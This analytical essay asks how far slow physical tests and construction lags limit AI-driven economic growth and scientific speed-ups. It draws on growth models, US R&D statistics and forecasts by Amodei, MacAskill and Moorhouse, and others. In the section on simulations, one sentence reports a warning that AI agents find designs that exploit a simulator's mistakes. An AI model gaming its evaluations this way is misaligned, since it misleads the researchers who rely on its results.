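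The simplest example is K′(t) = K(t)². If K starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) after t years and becomes infinite after one year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a result as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before K becomes infinite, although the model may describe growth well until that happens.

With a lag of one year, the equation becomes K′(t) = K(t − 1)². If K was 1 throughout the year before the start, it rises by 1 during the first year, to 2, because growth depends only on capital a year earlier. Growth in the second year depends only on capital in the first, when K never exceeded 2, so it is also finite. K reaches 4.3 after two years, 13.3 after three and about 78 after four.

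The same reasoning works for any lag T and any rule that turns a finite amount of capital into a finite rate of growth. Growth during each period of length T depends only on capital from before that period, which is finite, so capital is still finite when the period ends. Any future date is a finite number of these periods away, so capital is finite then too. Ord proves the equivalent result for AI systems that design their successors. If each pass through the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date.

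This guarantee puts no useful limit on speed. In the example, growth keeps accelerating, and K passes 1,000 during the fifth year. A lag of one second would also rule out infinite output, but nobody would notice the difference in practice.

The lag also has to apply to every channel through which the economy reproduces or improves itself. Suppose 1% of the effect in the example comes without a lag:

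K′(t) = K(t − 1)² + 0.01 K(t)².

K still reaches at least 78 after four years. The second term alone would then make it infinite within another 1.3 years. No average delay, however long, prevents this if some investment takes effect at once. With increasing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delay slows the rise in output but does not stop output from becoming infinite.

Software is the most plausible channel with almost no lag, because a better program can run on existing machines as soon as it is ready. Suppose output is A times K, and software improves A at the rate A′(t) = 0.5 A(t)², where A starts at 1. Output then becomes infinite after two years, just as factories ordered at the start begin to open, so new factories play no part in the rise.

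A channel without a lag removes the guarantee that output stays finite, but it does not necessarily make output infinite. If A grew in proportion to its level instead of the square of its level, it would rise exponentially and stay finite. Physical capital could also limit output even if software became perfect. If each unit of electricity needs a certain amount of steel and copper, better software can raise output only until the existing metal is in full use. Software also has lags. Ord estimates that one cycle of an AI feedback loop can take seconds for improvements to the tools around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for replacing the machines that print chips.

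### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the lag as fixed, but an economy that gained a lot from faster construction would spend heavily on shortening it. Ord works out how fast the lag would have to shrink to make infinite growth possible again. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, a hundred rounds take about ten years, but no finite time is long enough for infinitely many.

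Ord thinks the lag would probably stop shrinking at some minimum. If each round still improved the system by the same proportion, growth would speed up while rounds were getting shorter and then continue at a steady exponential rate. For a factory, that minimum might be the time concrete takes to harden or machines take to pass through their checks in order. Neither the Indian data nor the Pentagon's costs show how low the minimum might be, because nobody in those cases was trying to build as fast as physically possible.

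Lags can also grow when many firms build at the same time. A single firm can speed up a project by hiring more builders, but if every firm tries this, they will compete for the same cranes, transformers and electricians. Suppliers' queues, like those in a chip factory, lengthen sharply near full capacity, so a sudden boom could lengthen the average lag just when a shorter one would be most valuable.

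Wear lowers growth further. If 10% of capital wears out each year, growth with an sA of 1 and a two-year lag falls from 43% to 37%. The models with constant A also leave out shortages of land, ore and energy, which would reduce the output from each additional machine. They treat all capital as alike, although an economy could reproduce its computers much faster than its dams. The effect of this difference on total growth depends on how much of each the economy needs.

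The simplest growth models also assume that people already know what to build. A company that wants a thousand more copies of a working factory has to wait only for construction and start-up. But if the factory will use a new steel at high temperature, someone has to test the steel first, which may delay the start of construction by several years.

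## How much of the economy depends on slow tests

Official statistics sort spending by product, industry and type of work, not by how long a test takes, so American figures can give only rough bounds on how much of the economy depends on slow tests. The estimates range from about 3% of consumer spending to about half of what companies invest, mainly because they measure different things.

### What consumers buy

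FDA (2024) estimates that the products it regulates account for about 21 cents of every dollar American consumers spend, or more than $3.9 trillion. Walker and Nardinell explain that the agency's economists base this estimate mainly on government consumer-spending data.

The FDA's fact sheet for April 2023 exists in two versions, which give different estimates of consumer spending on the products it regulates. One gives 15 cents of each consumer dollar, or $2.1 trillion (FDA, 2023), and the other gives 21 cents, or $2.9 trillion (FDA, 2023). Both imply total consumer spending of about $14 trillion, so the versions probably differ in which products they include.

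Most of the 21 cents is spent on products that need no long trial. According to an older FDA presentation, companies must prove new drugs and complex medical devices safe and effective before selling them, but can sell cosmetics and dietary supplements without approval. The table estimates spending on the medical products. The figure for drugs is a round number close to what Americans spend on prescriptions, and the other two come from the FDA's import data.

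| Product | Basis | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Round number | $500 billion |
| Biologics, such as vaccines | Imports of $48 billion are 91% of sales | $53 billion |
| Medical devices | Imports of $129 billion are 62% of use | $207 billion |
| Total | | $760 billion |

If $3.9 trillion is 21% of consumer spending, total spending is about $18.6 trillion, and these products make up 4% of it. Without devices, many of which are too simple to need a long trial, the share is 3%. That still includes generic drugs, which need only a short comparison with the original. But the FDA's figures leave out aircraft, pesticides and power stations, which other agencies license and businesses mostly buy.

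### What companies research

Research spending is a better guide to which future products slow tests will delay. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys American companies every year. The table groups the 2023 figures from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*.

| Field | R&D in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and biotechnology | $131 billion | 18% |
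| Medical devices and diagnostics | $27 billion | 4% |
| Chemicals, plastics, metals and other materials | $14 billion | 2% |
| Cars, trucks and parts | $33 billion | 5% |
| Aircraft, missiles and spacecraft | $35 billion | 5% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | $49 billion | 7% |
| Software and internet services | about $219 billion | 30% |
| Everything else | about $214 billion | 30% |
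| Total | $722 billion | 100% |

The software figure is partly an estimate because NCSES withholds the amount for web search and similar services to protect individual companies. Subtracting every published amount from the total leaves $106 billion for six withheld categories. The other five totaled about $9 billion when NCSES last published them, which leaves roughly $97 billion for web search and similar services.

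The six physical fields in the table make up 40% of business R&D, and the two medical ones make up 22%. Other ways of sorting the money give similar medical shares. In NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, companies attributed 25% of their R&D to health or medical purposes. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* sorts companies by their main industry, and drug makers account for 18% of the R&D that companies paid for themselves. The share that goes to drugs and biotechnology was 17% in 2013, and the growth of software has not reduced it.

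Not all of the 40% is slow, since chip designers and car makers do a lot of their research on computers. The National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) puts software at 42% of business R&D, counting programs built into other products. Drug companies also spend heavily on work before any trial. Companies earned $31 billion worldwide for running phase I to III trials on behalf of others. This much narrower measure is only 3% of the worldwide R&D in the survey, but it leaves out trials that drug companies run themselves.

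Spending can also understate the delay. Testing a steel bar in a furnace costs little, but it may delay a new alloy for years. The survey covers only companies and excludes farms, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, so it misses some slow research, such as public wheat breeding like Nebraska's. Businesses carried out 77% of American R&D in 2024, and universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations did nearly all the rest.

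### What companies build and install

The time it takes to put up buildings and install machines also delays new technology. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the services provided by business capital grew by 2.7% in 2024 in private business outside farming. The parts below add up to slightly less because of rounding.

| Type of capital | Percentage points of growth | Typical wait |
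|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8 | Almost none to copy a finished program |
| Research and development | 0.7 | Months for some software, over ten years for a drug |
| Equipment | 0.5 | Days for a laptop, over a year for a set of chip-making machines |
| Structures | 0.3 | About two years for a new plant |
| Land, inventories, rental housing, films and books | 0.3 | Varies |

Equipment and structures together accounted for about 30% of the growth. Equipment's contribution has halved from 1.1 points in 2019, and more than half of it now comes from computers and other information-processing equipment.

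Physical capital's share is larger in actual spending than in the BLS figures, partly because a company that replaces a worn-out factory spends a lot of money without adding to its capital. In 2023, companies that did or funded R&D spent $829 billion in the United States on property, plant and equipment, $81 billion on purchased software and other intangible assets, and $722 billion on R&D. Physical capital was about half of the total.

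These construction lags matter little at ordinary growth rates, as the lagged-growth formula showed, but they would matter much more if the economy could otherwise double within months.

### Why the measures differ

Consumer spending shows what people use today, while R&D spending shows what companies are trying to change. All bread depends on wheat varieties that breeders tested in the field for years, but bakers don't have to wait for the next variety. Only a small part of next year's growth in wheat output depends on new trials. German breeders add about 0.056 tonnes per hectare a year to yields of about 7.5 tonnes, so delaying every new variety by a year would reduce a harvest by less than 1%.

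Food accounts for most of the spending on FDA-regulated products, but agriculture receives only about 1% of business R&D. Drugs, by contrast, account for about 3% of consumer spending but 18% of R&D.

Counting everything that has ever needed a slow test therefore exaggerates how much growth such tests can hold back. The count would include nearly all current output, since it depends on tested steel, medicines or crops. The R&D shares of 22% to 40% are more relevant to growth, although they don't measure how much growth R&D produces.

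### How much productivity growth comes from R&D

From 1987 to 2025, American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 2.0% a year in private business outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides this growth into three parts. In 2025, when productivity grew by 2.2%, more capital per hour worked contributed 0.9 percentage points and a more skilled workforce contributed 0.4. The remaining 0.8 was total factor productivity, the growth left after accounting for measured inputs. It includes the effects of new technology, but also of better organisation, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more productive uses.

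One of the two ways R&D contributes to labour productivity is through the return a company earns on a product it develops. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats this R&D as a form of capital. The index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, from the Federal Reserve's FRED database, tracks how much it adds to labour productivity. The index rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 102.3 in 2024, a gain of about 0.15% a year, or 7% of all labour-productivity growth. The contribution has risen recently, to about 0.26 points a year between 2020 and 2024.

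Other firms also learn from the research. BLS's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* calls these benefits spillovers and notes that they usually take longer to appear than the direct returns. They form part of total factor productivity, which grew by 0.9% a year over the whole period. If spillovers explained all of that growth, R&D would account for about 1.05 points of the 2.0, or roughly half. The real share must be lower, because total factor productivity also includes practical know-how, such as a chip factory learning to avoid defects, whether or not anyone records the work as research.

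By this accounting, formal R&D supplies between 7% and 50% of productivity growth. If every dollar of R&D contributes equally, and 22% to 40% of R&D depends on slow tests, then those tests affect about 2% to 20% of productivity growth.

The true dependence could be larger for two reasons. Statisticians count a faster computer as additional capital, but companies could not have bought it without earlier research, so investment and R&D are less separate than they appear in the accounts. Productivity also leaves out much of the benefit of medicine. A drug that gives a retired person five more years of life adds almost nothing to output per hour, so the life-years that Budish and colleagues estimated patients had lost to long cancer trials would barely appear in these figures.

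### Fields that advance separately or together

The range of 2% to 20% also assumes that a delay in one field does not hold up another. To see how much this matters, suppose that slow tests limit 20% of research to a 1.5-fold speed-up, while the other 80% becomes ten times faster. These are round numbers, not forecasts.

If the fields advance separately, the average speed-up is

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.3.

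Now suppose that every advance needs both kinds of research, one after the other. An advance that used to take ten years spent two of them on slow research and eight on the rest. The slow part now takes 1.33 years and the rest takes 0.8, for a total of 2.13 years. The speed-up is

1 / (0.2/1.5 + 0.8/10) = 4.7.

This is Amdahl's law, except that the slow part also gets somewhat faster. However fast the other 80% became, the speed-up could not exceed 1.5/0.2, or 7.5. If slow tests limited 40% of research instead of 20%, the two results would be 6.6 and 3.1.

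Economists describe the cases in between with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more progress in one field can make up for less in another. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the overall speed-up is

(0.2 × 1.5^ρ + 0.8 × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A very high σ gives 8.3, and a σ of 0.5 gives 4.7. As σ approaches zero, the slowest field determines the overall pace.

| How the fields combine | Other research 10 times faster | Other research 100 times faster |
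|---|---|---|
| Separately (very high σ) | 8.3 | 80.3 |
| σ = 0.61 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| One after the other (equivalent to σ = 0.5) | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Slowest field sets the pace (σ near 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

How fields combine matters more as the fast ones get faster. When the fast fields speed up tenfold, separate fields do less than twice as well as fields that work one after the other, but when the speedup is a hundredfold, they do 11 times as well.

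The value of 0.61 comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), where it describes tasks within AI research rather than whole fields of science. The paper's model works in almost the same way as earlier models of automation and growth, including that of Jones and Tonetti (2026), who examine how "weak links" limit the gains from AI across the economy. In such models, the tasks that machines cannot yet do limit the benefit of those they can.

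These models may be too optimistic about slow tests, because they assume people can move to the work that remains. Suppose AI does 80% of the tasks in Tadepalli's model at unlimited speed. Total research can rise up to 62-fold if all the researchers move to the other 20%, giving each of those tasks five times as many people, but only about 12-fold if nobody moves. Metallurgists freed from computer work by AI could put more steel bars in furnaces, but they could not make a 30,000-hour test finish sooner.

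The real economy contains both kinds of progress. A better payroll program does not have to wait for an osteoporosis trial, so the average of 8.3 is a reasonable guide for products like it. A driverless taxi service needs software, chips, batteries and a safety record, and a delay in any of them can delay the service. Even software that seems independent may need chips from a factory that takes three months to process a wafer.

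The 80% and 20% weights would also change as the economy grew. If the price of fast-moving products fell to a tenth and people bought three times as many, spending on them would fall by 70%. If spending on everything else stayed the same, their share of total spending would fall from 80% to about 55%, and the slow fields' share would rise from 20% to about 45%. Further progress in the fast fields would then add less to overall growth.

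## How far AI could shorten physical research

Forecasts of how much very capable AI could speed up physical research range from a century of progress within ten years to gradual change over several decades. Both optimists and sceptics accept that some experiments have to wait for changes in cells, patients or metals. They disagree about how many of these waits must happen one after another, whether existing data or simulations could replace them, and how much of the delay institutions cause.

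### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It concerns an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies that can direct laboratory staff and robots. Amodei expects even this system to meet five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
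- missing data, as in particle physics, where accelerators produce too few results to choose between theories
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws and people's willingness to change their habits
- the laws of physics

Within these limits, Amodei predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments. The same few researchers tend to make them, and many could have come sooner. For example, scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many discoveries also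 don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if the main limit is a minimum number of successive rounds of experiments. Five one-year rounds take five years whether each contains ten experiments or ten thousand. The table shows how many complete rounds of different lengths fit into a decade. The first length comes from Asimov Press, and the last three rows use figures from earlier cases.

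| One round | Length | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a gene and insert it into cells | Up to 1 week | 520 |
| Develop a drug, by Amodei's estimate | 1 year | 10 |
| Change an early step in making a chip | 3 months | 40 |
| Test an osteoporosis drug by bone density | 2 years | 5 |
| Test a new steel for a 100,000-hour rating | 3.75 years | 2 |

Amodei thinks medicine needs only "a few tries", which would fit in a decade even if many drugs take longer than a year to test. Ageing is harder because, as Amodei acknowledges, scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet being able to tell. To try several treatments in that time, they would need an early measurement that reliably predicts lifespan, but they could not check its predictions against actual lifespans for decades.

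The history of CRISPR only partly supports the argument that more ingenuity would shorten research. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared sequences on computers and found that the DNA between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. Experiments in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Cleverer researchers could probably have saved many of those years, but nobody could have found the match to viruses before other laboratories had sequenced them.

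### Six hundred times the research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated how much extra research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. If A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant, they assume that

A′/A = a S^0.75 A^(−2.4).

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. The exponent 0.75 means doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68% rather than 100%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has for the past century, technology improves by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year.

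An immediate tenfold speedup in progress takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises gradually instead, it has to double roughly every year.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress. But their formula treats thinking as the only input to research, and they acknowledge that the need for experiments and equipment would reduce the gain.

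In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which AI does the easily divided work first and then increasingly has to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. The growth rate of technology then rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that this leaves the case for a century of progress in a decade unclear. The case is weaker than they suggest, because progress reaches the 13-fold speed-up only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold each year, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, which gives 70 years of progress. Another hundredfold increase in effort would raise the final speed-up only from 13 to about 17.

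They still expect a century of progress, partly because fast fields could make up for slow ones. That works when fields advance separately, but much less well when a product needs progress in all of them. Their better argument is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing experiments and analysing results. In the chip-factory example, better-chosen changes reduced the number of three-month cycles from five to three. Extra thought could save many more cycles in fields where researchers now choose experiments poorly.

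### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to their book, If Anyone Builds It, that fast thinkers would keep working while slow tests ran. The table lists the alternatives they suggest and a condition each must meet.

| Instead of running a slow test | Works if |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | Those observations can rule out the other answers |
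| Find a faster test that is equally reliable | It measures the same thing as the slow one |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | They don't all share the same error |
| Combine many tests into one complicated one | Researchers can separate the effects |
| Build a device that experiments faster | The delay comes from handling, not from what is being tested |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | One design can cover all the likely answers |

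Wheat plots sown in the same year fail the third condition because they share weather. The fifth suggestion is more promising in molecular biology. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, which would replace many separate laboratory orders, although patients would not respond to the drugs any faster.

Replying to Amodei in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, a commenter asks how anyone can be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided. This is a good objection to calling a wait irreducible. For example, biologists usually grow DNA in *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, but Asimov Press notes that another bacterium doubles every 9.4 minutes. However, people also need evidence that a shortcut works. Trials could measure bone density instead of fractures only because earlier trials had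 counted fractures, and there are no such records to support a shortcut for a new kind of failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to show how much thinking can achieve. Astronomers confirmed during a 1919 eclipse that the sun's gravity bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years and argue that it delayed no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The history supports them in one respect. Einstein's first prediction, in 1911, gave half the correct bending, and he corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, more than three years before the eclipse measurements.

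Le Verrier correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing another unseen planet, but that planet did not exist. Relativity was more convincing because it gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit without any adjustment. A theory of why a drug causes strokes usually has many more uncertain parts than relativity, so several versions may fit the same data.

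Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished in 13 years instead of 15 and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Its researchers removed bottlenecks, but the project was still only 1.15 times as fast as planned. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because machines can read millions of fragments at once. The cost of reading one human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, according to Asimov Press.

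Understanding the genome has been much slower than sequencing it. To learn what the gene Akt1 does, researchers deleted it from mice, and about 40% died as newborns while the others appeared normal. The genome project is good evidence that clever people can speed up measurement, but little evidence that they can shorten a wait for animals or patients.

### Learning where mistakes are costly

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but their development took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research on people and organisations, from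 drug testing to economic policy, faces similar limits, and that societies should not let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

Waymo's record supports the claim of a slow start, but it also shows that practice can grow quickly afterwards. The company drove more than a third of its 271 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026. Part of the earlier delay occurred because its software could not yet drive well enough, and more capable AI might have shortened that part.

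The argument about social costs is strongest where an experiment could injure someone. It does not apply to tests on a steel bar in a furnace or cells in a dish, which researchers can run as often as they can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, so they disagree with the optimists about what AI will become as well as about the physical world.

Adoption takes time even after an invention works. Electricity brought factories no large gains for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Faster experiments would not remove this kind of delay, although AI could help with the redesign.

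### Mathematics and biology

Mathematics shows what AI can do when checking is fast. One OpenAI model has produced 722 manuscripts on open problems, and the AI model Claude has improved a long-standing lower bound on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. A program can check each step of a formal proof almost at once, so a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time.

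The speed of checking matters a great deal when each attempt depends on the last. 10,000 attempts in a row take about a week if each check takes a minute, but about 192 years if each check takes a week. Biologists can run many experiments side by side, but they cannot use this week's results to design experiments they have already started.

A search by Anthropic shows how far computing alone can get in biology. Its agents looked for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, used 949 agent sessions and produced 19 reports for people to review (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The repeats resembled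 CRISPR, but the genes that normally accompany CRISPR were missing.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software would have missed the pattern because it looks only for features people have specified in advance. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells read the repeats out as a set of short RNAs, but not that the enzyme was active or worked on those RNAs. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the system's function as unknown.

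A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes how independent the discovery was. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. Even if the Copenhagen team made the discovery first, the search shows that agents can examine a huge database in a day.

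Anthropic hopes that such searches will reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours, according to Zhang Mengran (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The effect on a whole project depends on the laboratory work that follows. If the analysis used to take three months and finding the system's function takes another two years, finishing the analysis in a day reduces the total from 27 months to just over 24. However, two weeks without an answer isn't evidence that the laboratory work will be slow. It took 20 years to get from the discovery of the first CRISPR repeats to experiments showing what they did.

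Protein design requires more physical testing than mathematics but less than drug development. Anthropic reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Researchers can measure binding much sooner than they can find out whether a drug helps patients, so this result is evidence that AI could speed up design, but not that it could shorten trials.

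### Whether existing data are enough

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is the best evidence that AI can extract answers from old data. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million protein structures. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s, which were exactly the kind of data it needed to predict. Biologists have no comparable data on how people respond to drugs that do not yet exist.

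*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary records show which things tend to occur together, but these may not cause one another. For instance, many early studies found fewer heart attacks among women who took hormone replacement therapy, but a large randomised trial published in 2002 found no such protection. The women who chose the treatment had been healthier to begin with. A better reasoner might have suspected this, but could not have measured the treatment's effect from records that left out the relevant differences.

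Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are good at finding designs that exploit a simulator's mistakes. Even when nothing is searching for those mistakes, the top score usually overstates how good the design is. Suppose the simulator's random errors are as large as the real differences between designs, and both follow a bell curve. The best-scoring design out of a million will appear about 6.9 standard deviations better than average but will really be about 3.4 better. That is still an excellent design, so a rough simulator can save many experiments, but a high score doesn't prove that a design works.

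Yudkowsky and Soares cite robots that learned to move in simulation as evidence that thinking can replace testing. Engineers know the mechanics of a robot's joints well and can quickly check the result on a real machine. In a less successful medical example, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors spotting the sepsis first.

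Better AI could catch many errors of that kind. It would have more trouble with an effect that is missing from both the data and the theory, as the late weakening of Grade 91 steel was until tests had run long enough to show it.

### What automated laboratories have sped up

When ideas are easier to generate, demand for experiments increases. Tomašev and colleagues argue that if laboratories don't expand, automated hypothesis generation will only move the backlog to experimental testing. Robots could help clear it. A robot that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for one person, so it can do about four times as much at the same speed.

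Researchers have measured larger gains when an algorithm also chooses the experiments. In 2020 Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool let a mobile robot search for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the first ones. The battery search by Attia and colleagues took 16 days instead of 560, although much of that saving came from predicting each cell's life early. Both searches used short tests with results that instruments could measure automatically.

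After a laboratory makes a material, someone still has to confirm that it is a discovery. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of them was new. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise distinguishes between proposing an experiment, carrying it out and validating the result. It describes ChemAgents, a system that physically completed six multi-step chemistry tasks and a seventh task in a new laboratory. The system showed that it could follow a prescribed plan, but nobody had independently confirmed the products. Google's Co-Scientist, by contrast, proposed leukaemia treatments that human experts selected and tested on cells.

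Automation is spreading to other kinds of experiment. MIT Physics' *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand* (2026) describes a robotic optics laboratory, and SelectScience's *Robotic platform automates metal tests* describes one that heat-treats and tests metals. The metals laboratory could prepare many more alloys for a creep test, but it would not shorten the test.

In *Must Go Faster*, Ball (2026) quotes the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik as saying that an automated laboratory takes years to build but then runs "like a Ferrari". Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that run around the clock and asks whether scientists can trust them to get the experiments right. Faults can cause further delays. Asimov Press quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from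 a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. To catch this, a robot would need to notice the oily film in the dish, as a person might.

Scientists may also be unwilling to hand over delicate work. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists for *Beyond the Desk*. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in rodents' brains considered the surgery too important to risk an AI mistake. A biochemist found AI tools hard to access while working with delicate equipment at a clean-room bench. Scientists also felt that AI could not match an expert's practical judgement, such as that of a field roboticist who improvised materials to get equipment working at a remote volcano. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and better robots could solve some of them.

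### How much of the delay is institutional

The optimists' case is strongest for delays that people could choose to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The FDA held a key meeting on it almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The approval of bone density as an endpoint involved a much longer delay of this kind. AI could prepare and check the documents in such cases within days, but officials would still have to agree to act faster.

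People keep some of these delays on purpose. R&D World quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences work, advising companies not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA on its own. A human check adds little time to a trial that lasts years, but it could become the slowest step in a laboratory where machines complete a round of experiments every hour.

Recruiting patients is partly an organisational problem, and AI could help hospitals find suitable people sooner. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could also make recruitment harder by designing treatments for smaller groups of patients. Suppose a drug for IPF, the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat, suits only a fifth of patients. At rentosertib's planned pace, enrolling 320 of them would take almost 11 years instead of 26 months. If the drug worked twice as well in that group, the trial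 would need only 80 patients, but enrolling them would still take about 32 months. The drug would have to work more than 2.2 times as well for the smaller trial to enrol its patients sooner.
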